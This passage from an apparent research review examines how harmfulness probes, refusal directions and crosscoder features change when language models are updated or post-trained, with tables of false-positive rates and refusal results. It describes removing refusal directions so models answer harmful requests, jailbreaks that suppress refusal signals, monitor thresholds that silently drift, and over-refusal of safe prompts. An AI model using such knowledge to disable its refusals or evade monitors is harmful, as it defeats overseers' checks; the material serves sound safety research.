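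The v0.2 update also raised the base of the rotary position encoding, which represents each token's place in the text, from 10,000 to 1,000,000. This could have affected the scores. The update also removed a 4,096-token limit on how far back the model can attend, which should make no difference to short prompts.

Mistral's base model provides some evidence against that explanation. It went through the same two configuration changes between v0.1 and v0.2, but the false-positive rate at the selected layer stayed almost the same (1.01 times the old rate, 95% range 0.89 to 1.19). That comparison used a different probe and different prompts, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the cause lies in how Mistral trained the chat models.

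Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 was also the successor in the first phase's most extreme result. Harmless prompts scored much higher in it than in its base model, then much lower in v0.2. v0.1 may be unusual, and v0.2 may have moved the scores back to a more typical level. The two results come from different probes and prompt formats, so they can't be combined to check this. One permissive update is also not enough to show how often this happens.

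### Later stages of post-training move the line less

The false-positive rate changed much less in the last four rows of the table. After supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, each further step multiplied the rate by between 0.78 and 1.06, compared with 5.87 for the step from OLMo-2's base model to its supervised version.

Other studies show a similar pattern. *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim describe, followed probes across the post-training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, with thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The probes' rankings of prompts survived, but the thresholds drifted. Updates to a model that had already been post-trained moved the thresholds less than updates to the base model did. Another anonymous submission, *Fighting the Drift*, compared frozen probes with retrained ones on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B,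 and found that most of the gap between them appeared after the supervised stage.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a property unrelated to harm. It examined probes for whether a model represents a prompt as a test, using Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The probe directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reasoning training had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction. This supports the idea that activations in general stabilize after the first stage of post-training. It doesn't show whether thresholds stay the same, since the scores along a direction can shift even if the direction doesn't change.

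The two phases differ in too many ways for their results to be compared directly, even though eight of nine comparisons moved by a factor of two or more in the first phase and only three of nine did in the second. In the first phase, Shire and Kim fed raw text to both models, even when the successor was a chat model that normally receives its prompts inside a template. In the second, they used each chat model's own template, used more calibration prompts, and chose the updates by a rule fixed in advance, which they had not done in the first.

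Prompt format is a serious confound within the second phase too. The switch to Llama-3.1 adds a default system prompt, and the OLMo-2 supervised model receives a template where its base model received raw text. These are the two second-phase updates in which the main probe's false-positive rate at least doubled. When Shire and Kim instead read only the last token, the same two updates roughly halved the rate, and Qwen2.5 went from almost no change to a quarter of the old rate. (The last-token probes also use a newly selected layer in some cases, so the token may not be the only reason.)

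How a model's line between harmful and harmless appears to move therefore depends on the probe. Of the second-phase results, only the fall in the Mistral update and the relative stability of the later post-training steps hold with both probes.

### What the mean and spread explain

Shire and Kim propose a simple account of these changes, which they call the two-moment model. It assumes that an update only shifts and stretches the scores of harmless prompts. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of those scores in the parent, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities in the successor. The model converts each old score s into

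s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the converted scores reach the threshold T. A converted score reaches T exactly when the old score satisfies

s ≥ μ₀ + (T − μ₁) · σ₀/σ₁

The right-hand side is a threshold on the parent. So if the two-moment model is correct, keeping the same threshold for the successor has the same effect on the false-positive rate as moving the threshold on the parent. In the example where the mean rose to 1 and the spread to 1.3, the equivalent threshold on the parent is (2.33 − 1)/1.3, or about 1.02.

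Before computing the second-phase test scores, Shire and Kim registered a prediction that the model would be within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change in at least 80% of 63 combinations of update and layer. It was that close in 90.5%, and a version that allowed for the shift but not the stretch was that close in 73.0%. Many of the combinations had barely changed, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was within that factor of the observed change in 17 and the shift-only version in 9.

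Two numbers account for most of the drift, though the fit is worse where the drift is large. The model can explain changes only after the fact, because calculating μ₁ and σ₁ requires the successor's scores.

A developer can check whether the false-positive rate has changed by running stored harmless prompts through the successor, computing the mean and spread of the scores, and estimating the new rate on the assumption that the scores are Gaussian. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in the first phase, this check flagged 92% of those where the rate had doubled or halved and passed 90% of the others. A rule that Shire and Kim built from Duan's AUC criteria flagged about 2% of the combinations where the rate had doubled or halved.

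### Which prompts change sides?

A successor can have the same false-positive rate as its parent and still flag many different borderline prompts. Suppose the two models' scores on harmless prompts are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, which is quite high, and each model has its own threshold that flags 1% of them. The successor then flags only about 54% of the harmless prompts that the parent flagged.

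The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, two small Microsoft models, looks like an example of this. The frozen probe's false-positive rate on harmless WildGuardMix prompts rose by only 17%, but it flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words innocently. The share of unsafe XSTest prompts it flagged, which use the same words, rose only from 55.0% to 58.9%. A uniform shift small enough to raise the overall false-positive rate by 17% should not double the rate on one kind of harmless prompt. More likely, innocent uses of alarming words moved closer to the harmful side while most other prompts stayed where they were. The evidence is suggestive at best, because XSTest has only 250 safe prompts and this update also changed the position settings.

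Each of the four later steps of OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 raised the number of safe XSTest prompts flagged by between 0% and 14%. With the last-token probe, the two Tülu 3 steps again barely changed the number, but OLMo-2's DPO step tripled it and its final step raised it by a third.

Shire and Kim's LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B v0.1 suggest that harmless prompts move across the line partly because of the data used for fine-tuning. After 25 steps on ordinary instructions (Alpaca), the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target, compared with 21 times after 25 steps on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF). Longer training didn't make the rate worse in either case.

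At the layer the probe normally uses, both kinds of training moved the harmless prompts mostly in directions that don't affect the probe's score. After 25 steps, the cosine between the shift and the probe direction was −0.001 for ordinary instructions and 0.041 for safety data. A cosine of 0.041 is nearly a right angle, but the safety-data shift was long enough that its component along the probe direction still mattered. That component pointed towards "harmful" and was more than fifty times as large as the one from ordinary instructions.

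Shire and Kim interpret this to mean that safety training makes a model treat more requests as suspicious, including harmless ones. That is the natural reading, but it rests on a single training run per condition. If it is right, at least part of the drift is a real change in what the model counts as harmful. The rest may be a change of scale that the model's later layers compensate for. A frozen threshold can't separate the two, because it shows only which requests the probe flags, not which ones the model refuses. Finding out whether released models refuse different requests from their predecessors requires comparing their replies.

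### Resetting the threshold

The easiest repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the successor and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels and leaves the probe itself unchanged. In all nine first-phase comparisons, it brought the average false-positive rate on new prompts back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a more general version for security software. For every release, it converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which, for example, 0.5 always means that one harmless input in 1,000 would score that high. The paper tests this on credit card fraud, but its rule for the number of harmless examples applies to any detector. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r (with about 95% confidence), one needs

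n ≈ 4/(r²p)

With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, r is about 0.63, so a single reset could plausibly give a rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. The near-perfect averages above come from 1,000 reshuffles, but a developer gets only one reshuffle. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 harmless examples.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. After Mistral-7B v0.1 was updated from base to chat, the share of harmful prompts caught by the reset probe fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on Aegis and from 71.3% to 62.6% on WildGuardMix. In the other seven comparisons, the probe did about as well as before or better. Duan's harmfulness probe did worse on detection rate. Its median AUC fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points,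 even though the threshold could be reset for each model.

How much accuracy a new threshold can recover depends on whether the scores have shifted or the two classes have moved closer together. In Varshney's constructed data, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal weakened. Varshney suggests regressing the successor's scores on the parent's for the same prompts to see whether the scores have shifted or shrunk.

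*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on small numbers of samples, then reset a frozen probe's threshold to a 5% false-positive target using 100 harmless prompts. The probe's accuracy across conditions ranged from 0.500 (chance) to 0.848 before the reset and from 0.595 to 0.850 after it, so in the worst case it still caught only about a quarter of harmful prompts. The false-positive rate on new prompts was between 4% and 9%, about as close to the target as one should expect with 100 examples.

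### Who decides where the line belongs?

A threshold reset relies on the judgment of whoever labelled the stored prompts as harmless. It assumes that those labels are right, that the prompts resemble the ones the successor will receive, and that 1% is still the correct share to flag. *The Base Case* found that resetting failed to restore the rate when the harmless prompts and the prompts used to validate the threshold came from different populations.

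The assumption about the 1% is harder to notice. In the toy example, 5% of the harmless prompts might be questions about doses of medicine. If these questions get the same scores as harmful prompts in the successor, and nothing else changes, AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.959. That drop is well short of Duan's cutoff for a large one. With the old threshold, the probe would flag 4.7% of harmless prompts and still catch 75% of harmful ones. To get back to 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.84, and the probe then catches only 20% of harmful prompts.

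In this case the successor's concept of harm really has broadened, and resetting the threshold hides the change by making the alarm miss most of the prompts it should catch. The developer would do better to check which harmless prompts score above the old threshold. They may decide that the successor is right to classify some of them as harmful.

How much work the model's own concept of harm can save depends on how the successor's scores have changed. If they have only shifted or stretched, the ranking is intact and 1,000 harmless examples are enough to put the line back. That takes much less work than writing out a definition of harm. But if a category has moved across the line, only someone who already knows where it belongs can tell whether the change is an error or an improvement.

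Repairs that use ordinary traffic instead of stored harmless prompts need no labels but require stronger assumptions. One sets the new threshold to flag the same share of all traffic as before, which works while the mix of requests stays constant. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful requests from 1% to 5%, the repair adjusted for the extra harmful requests as if the scores had drifted, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful Aegis prompts. They cite an anonymous paper on vision-language models, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, which shows that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can be right for every update, because higher scores may mean either that the scale has changed or that there is more to flag.

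Realignment maps the successor's activations back to the parent's, keeps the old probe and threshold, and is judged against the parent instead. Duan judged this repair by AUC. Shire and Kim also checked the false-positive rate, using maps fitted on 1,000 stored harmless prompts. The realigned probes all kept an acceptable AUC, but so did the unrepaired ones. With a ridge map (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients), the false-positive rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates and fine-tunes they tried. With a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations and move their centre, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27.

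A likely reason is that these maps minimise the average error over whole activation vectors, whereas a 1% threshold depends on the scores of a few extreme prompts. A thousand prompts is also a small sample for fitting a map between vectors with thousands of entries, so more data might help. *Fighting the Drift* likewise found that realignment closed much of the gap to a retrained probe, but that it could stop improving before matching the retrained probe, or do worse than no repair.

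Even a perfect map between the two models' representations would only reproduce the parent's line between harmful and harmless. If the developer retrained the model because the parent wrongly treated medical questions as harmful, the realigned monitor would still flag them.

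## Does the refusal direction survive retraining?

Researchers test a refusal direction by steering a model with it and counting how often the model refuses. This is closer to a test of behavior than probing is, and much less seems to carry over from parent to successor on this test than on probing.

### Base models already refuse

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. The models answered harmful requests they normally refuse when the researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless requests when they added it. The researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only during post-training, in which case a base model would have no refusal direction to pass on.

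Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models also refuse many harmful requests. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen1.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-1-7B, and counted replies that opened with a typical refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused about 3% of harmless requests.

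In Qwen and Gemma, the chat model's refusal direction also worked in the base model. Adding it made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, and removing it nearly eliminated their refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

LLaMA-1-7B behaved differently. Its developers collected its training text before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's responses. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were blunt, and when its own refusal direction was added, it often responded that it didn't understand the request. Removing a refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA-1-7B, Vicuna's own direction controlled refusals but the base model's did not. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA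 1 is also a weaker model, which might explain the difference.

### Testing the base model's direction in its successors

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a base model's refusal direction works in the models made from it. Its main example is Llama-3.1-8B and two successors, Meta's chat model, Instruct, and a supervised fine-tune (SFT) from the Tülu 3 project. Different organisations trained the two successors from the same base, so neither was made from the other.

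For each model, the researchers took the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at every layer and token position, and kept the candidate direction that most affected refusals. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with both successors' directions. The researchers then tested the directions on 100 new prompts of each kind. The table gives the share of replies that opened with a refusal phrase.

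| Model tested | Direction used | Harmful prompts refused (direction removed) | Harmless prompts refused (direction added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| | base | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| SFT | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| | SFT | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| | base | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Instruct | none | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| | Instruct | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| | SFT | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| | base | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The Instruct model's refusals depend almost entirely on its own refusal direction and hardly at all on the base model's. They depend to an intermediate degree on the SFT model's direction, so two separate rounds of post-training on the same base seem to have produced partly the same mechanism.

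Directions for truthfulness transferred much better. Du and colleagues built them in the same way from true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. A classifier based on the base model's direction was about as accurate on Instruct as one based on Instruct's own direction. Across six sets of statements, the difference ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate to 3.8 points more accurate. The base model's direction was also about as good at switching Instruct's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

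In one exception to the table's general pattern, adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is easily pushed into refusing, and that later preference training made Instruct harder to push. This explanation is speculative because the two models also differ in their data and developers. But the result shows that the base direction is still related to refusal after post-training in at least one successor.

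Results for other model families are more mixed than the paper's summary, which calls forward transfer limited. Removing the base model's direction from the chat version of Qwen1.5-0.5B cut refusals of harmful prompts from 0.85 to 0.13, close to the 0.04 reached by removing the chat model's own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base direction cut refusals only from 0.98 to 0.87, while removing the chat model's own direction cut them to 0.00. Adding the base direction to make the models refuse harmless prompts worked poorly in both, with refusals reaching 0.27 in Qwen and 0.09 in Gemma.

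### Why transfer works better backward than forward

Kissane and colleagues mostly succeeded in transferring directions from a chat model back to its base model, while Du and colleagues mostly failed to transfer them from an earlier model to a later one. This asymmetry doesn't show that post-training builds a new mechanism that happens to work in the old model too, because it could also arise if the mechanism never changed.

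Suppose that just before a model replies, its average activation on the prompts it will refuse differs from its average on the prompts it will accept by a vector R, and that R is the same in the base model and the chat model. If a model refuses a share p of harmful prompts and a share q of harmless ones, the refusals contribute (p − q)R to the difference between its two class averages. The prompts also differ in topic and style, which contributes another vector, D. The extracted direction is therefore

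r = (p − q)R + D

In Du and colleagues' data, p − q is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20 for the Llama base model and 0.98 for Instruct. The base model's direction contains about a fifth as much of R because the base model seldom refuses.

Suppose, for example, D is as long as R and at right angles to it, and the two models' Ds are unrelated. The cosine between the two extracted directions is then only 0.14, even though both models have the same R. Adding Instruct's direction to the base model moves its activations by 0.98R, and adding the base direction to Instruct moves them by 0.20R. Removing the base direction from Instruct would leave 96% of any movement along R, while removing Instruct's own direction would leave 51%.

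A low cosine and poor forward transfer are weak evidence that post-training replaced the mechanism, because the base direction may just be a poor measurement of it. Even in the base model, removing that direction lowered refusals only from 0.21 to 0.17.

This explanation fits LLaMA 1 less well. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, so its direction should have contained a lot of R, but the direction still failed in Vicuna. Post-training probably did change the refusal mechanism in that case, perhaps from one that produces replies like "I don't understand" to one that produces replies like "I won't".

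Two other results fit the idea that directions transfer best from the model where the behaviour is most developed. In Maruyama and Pace's steering test, directions from post-trained snapshots of OLMo 3 7B had a much stronger effect than directions from earlier snapshots. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat further while disturbing its internal activations, which is meant to make refusals more robust. The retrained model's refusal direction affected refusals more than the original's did, even in the original model.

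Abbas and colleagues measured how activations differed between paired harmful and harmless prompts. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences in the successor, compared with about 54% in the original. The adversarial training seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions, so a single vector captured more of it. These results come from one model family, and adversarial training is an unusual kind of update.

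Factual knowledge shows the reverse asymmetry. Du and colleagues found that copying activations about facts from a base model to its post-trained version almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Base models already represent facts well, and post-training adds new ways of representing them that the base model can't use.

### Different training methods produce different directions

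Comparing several successors of one base model avoids the problem that base models seldom refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests by three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that reason about whether a request is safe before answering, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

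In all three model families, each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from training on reasoning examples. The components that mattered most for refusal also differed. In Llama, the component with the largest effect was a single attention head after ordinary fine-tuning, but an MLP block, which processes each token separately, after training on reasoning examples.

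Any two training runs should differ somewhat, but probably much less than this. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the same post-training on the same 1-billion-parameter base models, changing only the order of the examples. The resulting refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, and each worked in the other copy nearly as well as that copy's own direction, or better. Directions from separate pretraining runs, however, were almost at right angles. Retraining therefore need not move the refusal direction far. The training data and method seem to matter more.

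Nguyen and colleagues' methods also led to different refusal behavior. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful StrongREJECT prompts, some of them disguised, that got a harmful answer. The second is the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
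| Supervised | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

The two supervised versions of Gemma learned from the same prompts, but one refuses 36% of the safe XSTest prompts and the other refuses 0.8%. In practice they treat very different sets of requests as harmful. (The comparison with ORPO is less clean, because its training set had about 11,000 prompts instead of 20,000.)

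The cosine similarity between two refusal directions is a poor predictor of these differences. In Gemma's later layers, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO had a similarity of 0.72 to 0.8, which is high for this literature. But the model with ordinary fine-tuning gave harmful answers to 31% of the StrongREJECT prompts, while the ORPO model gave none.

A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct directions that produce different styles of refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that finds new refusal directions during training, and checks whether the earlier ones still work in the finished model. In finished versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, four to six directions per model still worked, in that each could make the model refuse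 more than a fifth of harmless requests. So even if a successor's strongest direction differs from its parent's, the parent's direction might still be active alongside it.

### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) looked in five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, for a small set of directions that contained everything a model had learned about safety and nothing else, and didn't find one. If such a set existed, developers could protect those directions during retraining.

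Ponkshe and colleagues first studied the directions in which a model's weights change most during safety training, which earlier defences had treated as the place where safety is stored. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on maths problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The maths training was more effective, and the harmful training more harmful, than when they kept the part along random directions. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on the model.

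Filtering the same directions out of the update didn't help either. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the maths data, filtering reduced harmfulness and maths ability together. They also compared the updates from maths, harmful and safety training. The harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair, although one might expect them to change the same weights in opposite ways.

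Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts and found that the two occupied overlapping subspaces. This is consistent with the success of linear probes, because two classes can be separable even when their subspaces overlap. For example, two classes might each have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with their centres 4 apart along the second. The first axis accounts for most of the variation in both classes, so their main subspaces are the same, but a probe along the second axis still has an AUC of 0.998.

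A model can therefore have a harmfulness direction without having a safety subspace that developers could isolate. The findings about weights matter more for successors, because they suggest that a developer can't easily retrain a model on other tasks while keeping its safety training intact.

### Recognition may persist while the link to refusal changes

Two studies compared Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version and got seemingly opposite results. Tsatsos found that the harmfulness direction turned by only 24° between them, a cosine of 0.91, and that a frozen probe kept working. Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between the two models' refusal directions.

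The obvious way to reconcile the two is to suppose that post-training keeps the model's representation of harm but changes how that representation leads to a refusal. Several studies of individual models support the idea that the representation is separable from the process that turns it into a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the internal signal for refusal while the signal for harm stays strong. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very large increases along an axis for recognising harm don't produce refusals when the components that carry out refusals are missing. Zhao and colleagues did get refusals by adding a harmfulness direction, but they used intact models, in which the link between harm and refusal was presumably still working.

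*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives an example where the link between recognizing harm and refusing varies even though recognition stays the same. In a multilingual model, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95, yet the model refused unevenly across languages. At every layer, the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction.

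*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) makes the most direct claim about successors. It describes the mechanism that triggers refusals as newly built in post-training, because the mechanism's direction has a cosine of only 0.155 with the closest precursor in the base model, about twice what the paper's control comparison would give. The paper also finds that refusal in an OLMo model depends on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the model's broader moral judgment. The separation between harm and refusal seems well supported, but the cosine is weaker evidence that the mechanism is new, since two models with exactly the same refusal vector had a cosine of 0.14 in the calculation above.

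### Could token position or the chat template explain it?

The two Llama studies also differ in method. Tsatsos gave both models the same raw text and averaged over the last eight tokens. Du and colleagues used the official chat template for Instruct and a simpler one of their own for the base model. Their selection procedure also led them to use the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last token in Instruct. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between directions from two token positions within a single model, so a change of position alone could produce a very low cosine. The truthfulness directions came from the same layer and token in all three Llama models, so the contrast with refusal may be smaller than it looks.

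Templates may matter too. Among Du and colleagues' three model families, removing the base direction worked best in Qwen, the only family whose base and chat models shared a template. Base models' refusals are also sensitive to format. In a comment on their post, Kissane and colleagues report that Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain format and all of them after a system prompt that described a helpful assistant, though many of those refusals were claims of incompetence.

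But token position probably can't explain why the base direction fails in Instruct. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the selection procedure often chose different tokens in copies of the same model, and the directions still worked when swapped between copies. The failure therefore probably reflects a real difference between base and Instruct, either a changed mechanism or weak refusal in the base model.

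The other half of the explanation, that recognition persists, also has a problem. Chang and colleagues extracted harmfulness directions at the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had found the harm signal. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the request's final token accounted for at least 97% of the variation in prompts' scores. Most of the harmful prompts used to build the directions ended in a word, and most of the harmless ones didn't. Even if such a direction survived retraining, that wouldn't show that a concept of harm had survived. Zhao and colleagues' steering results are harder to dismiss, because a direction for punctuation should not make a model call a cake harmful. Tsatsos's probes also did much better on XSTest than a text-only classifier.

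### Evidence from judgments other than refusal

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, more directly tested the distinction between representing something and using it, though on judgments unrelated to harm. He compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. On negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model's activations. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers by teaching them to use information they already represented.

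Laubrock then located the change by copying internal states between the base and post-trained versions. From the middle layers on, the repair was in the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. Refusal directions usually come from the corresponding part of a chat prompt. Token position may therefore be part of the explanation, because these tokens are where post-training changes how a model uses what it represents.

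"The same representation with a new readout" is only an approximation, though. In the four models that Laubrock traced, the representation of the statement in earlier layers also contributed to the repair, strongly in one of them. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, combining the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another showed that this change came from weights in the early layers.

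There is some evidence that a model's recognition of harm changes along with its refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five models on harmful data reduced their probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A defence that preserved refusals also kept the harmfulness directions closer to those of the original models, although it didn't target those directions. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that similar fine-tuning leaves the signal of harm largely unchanged, because a direction can change while harmful and harmless inputs remain easy to separate.

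If post-training does rebuild the link, which feature it links to refusal depends on the training data. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it tended to attribute human writing to AI and AI writing to humans. It had learned to use a feature that distinguishes the two in news but has the opposite association in chats. Safety training could go wrong in the same way if its examples are mostly about weapons and fraud and the feature they link to refusal is missing from a polite request for someone's home address.

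## What do crosscoders show about safety features in two versions of a model?

A change that affects only one kind of harm may not show up in a single harmfulness or refusal direction. Crosscoders split the activations of two models into thousands of narrower features, so researchers can look for features that only one model has. Researchers have found some refusal features this way, but the design of standard crosscoders makes them poorly suited to checking whether a feature covers the same requests in both models.

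### How a crosscoder works

Crosscoders extend an older tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each dictionary entry is a latent. It has a fixed direction, dⱼ, and a strength, fⱼ(x), which is zero on most inputs and positive on inputs that contain whatever the latent represents, such as Python code. Papers usually call the strength the latent's activation, which is easy to confuse with the model's activation vector. An encoder computes the strengths from h(x), and a decoder stores the directions. Training adjusts both so that the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength, comes close to h(x) with few latents active.

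If researchers train a separate SAE on each of two models, latent 500 in one has nothing to do with latent 500 in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided this problem by training one dictionary on both models. They gave the models the same text and had the encoder combine the two activations into a single strength for each latent:

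fⱼ(x) = ReLU(eⱼᴬ·hᴬ(x) + eⱼᴮ·hᴮ(x) + cⱼ)

Here A and B are the two models, the vectors e and the number c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder has two directions for each latent, one per model, and rebuilds each activation with that model's own directions:

hᴬ(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x)dⱼᴬ + bᴬ

hᴮ(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x)dⱼᴮ + bᴮ

Training minimises the squared errors of both approximations plus a penalty:

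loss = ‖error in A‖² + ‖error in B‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

The penalty, known as an L1 penalty, keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets how much it counts. If a latent helps to rebuild only B's activations, its direction in A adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. Researchers can therefore compare the lengths of the two directions to see which model uses the latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this measure, the relative decoder norm:

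Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖dⱼᴮ‖ − ‖dⱼᴬ‖) / max(‖dⱼᴬ‖, ‖dⱼᴮ‖))

If A is the base model and B is the chat model, Δ is 0 for a latent that only the base model uses, 0.5 for one whose directions in the two models are equally long, and 1 for one that only the chat model uses. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

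Here is an invented example in which activations have only two entries:

| Latent | Direction in base model | Direction in chat model | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 | shared |
| About to refuse | (0, 0.05) | (1, 0) | 0.975 | chat-only |

Suppose a request for a pipe bomb activates the "harmful request" latent at strength 3 and the "about to refuse" latent at strength 2. With the biases at zero, the crosscoder reconstructs the base model's activation as 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 0.05) = (1.8, 2.5), and the chat model's as 3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (1, 0) = (4.4, 1.8). The penalty is λ × [3 × (1 + 1) + 2 × (0.05 + 1)] = 8.1λ. The two directions of the shared "harmful request" latent have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

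Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, and between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way here. They couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, and they present all these findings as preliminary.

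### Why shared features can look exclusive

When Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only. Most of these were also present in the base model. The researchers attribute the false labels to two effects of the L1 penalty.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation on some prompt, and a vector of length 0.4 in the same direction to the base model's. If λ is 1 and a single latent represents the feature, the crosscoder chooses the length a of its contribution to the base model so as to minimise

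(0.4 − a)² + a

The best value for a would be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, but lengths can't be negative, so training sets a to 0. The contribution to the chat model also shrinks by 0.5, from 2 to 1.5. Δ is then exactly 1, although the base model has the feature at a fifth of its strength in the chat model. Even a feature with length 0.7 in the base model would shrink to 0.2, compared with 1.5 in the chat model. Its Δ would be 0.93, so it would count as chat-only.

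The other effect is latent decoupling, in which one concept splits into two latents. A shared latent with strength 3 and directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, in units of λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with strength 3 and a direction of length 1, have a combined penalty of 3 + 3 = 6 and reconstruct the same activations. The training loss therefore doesn't favor one shared latent over two separate ones. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

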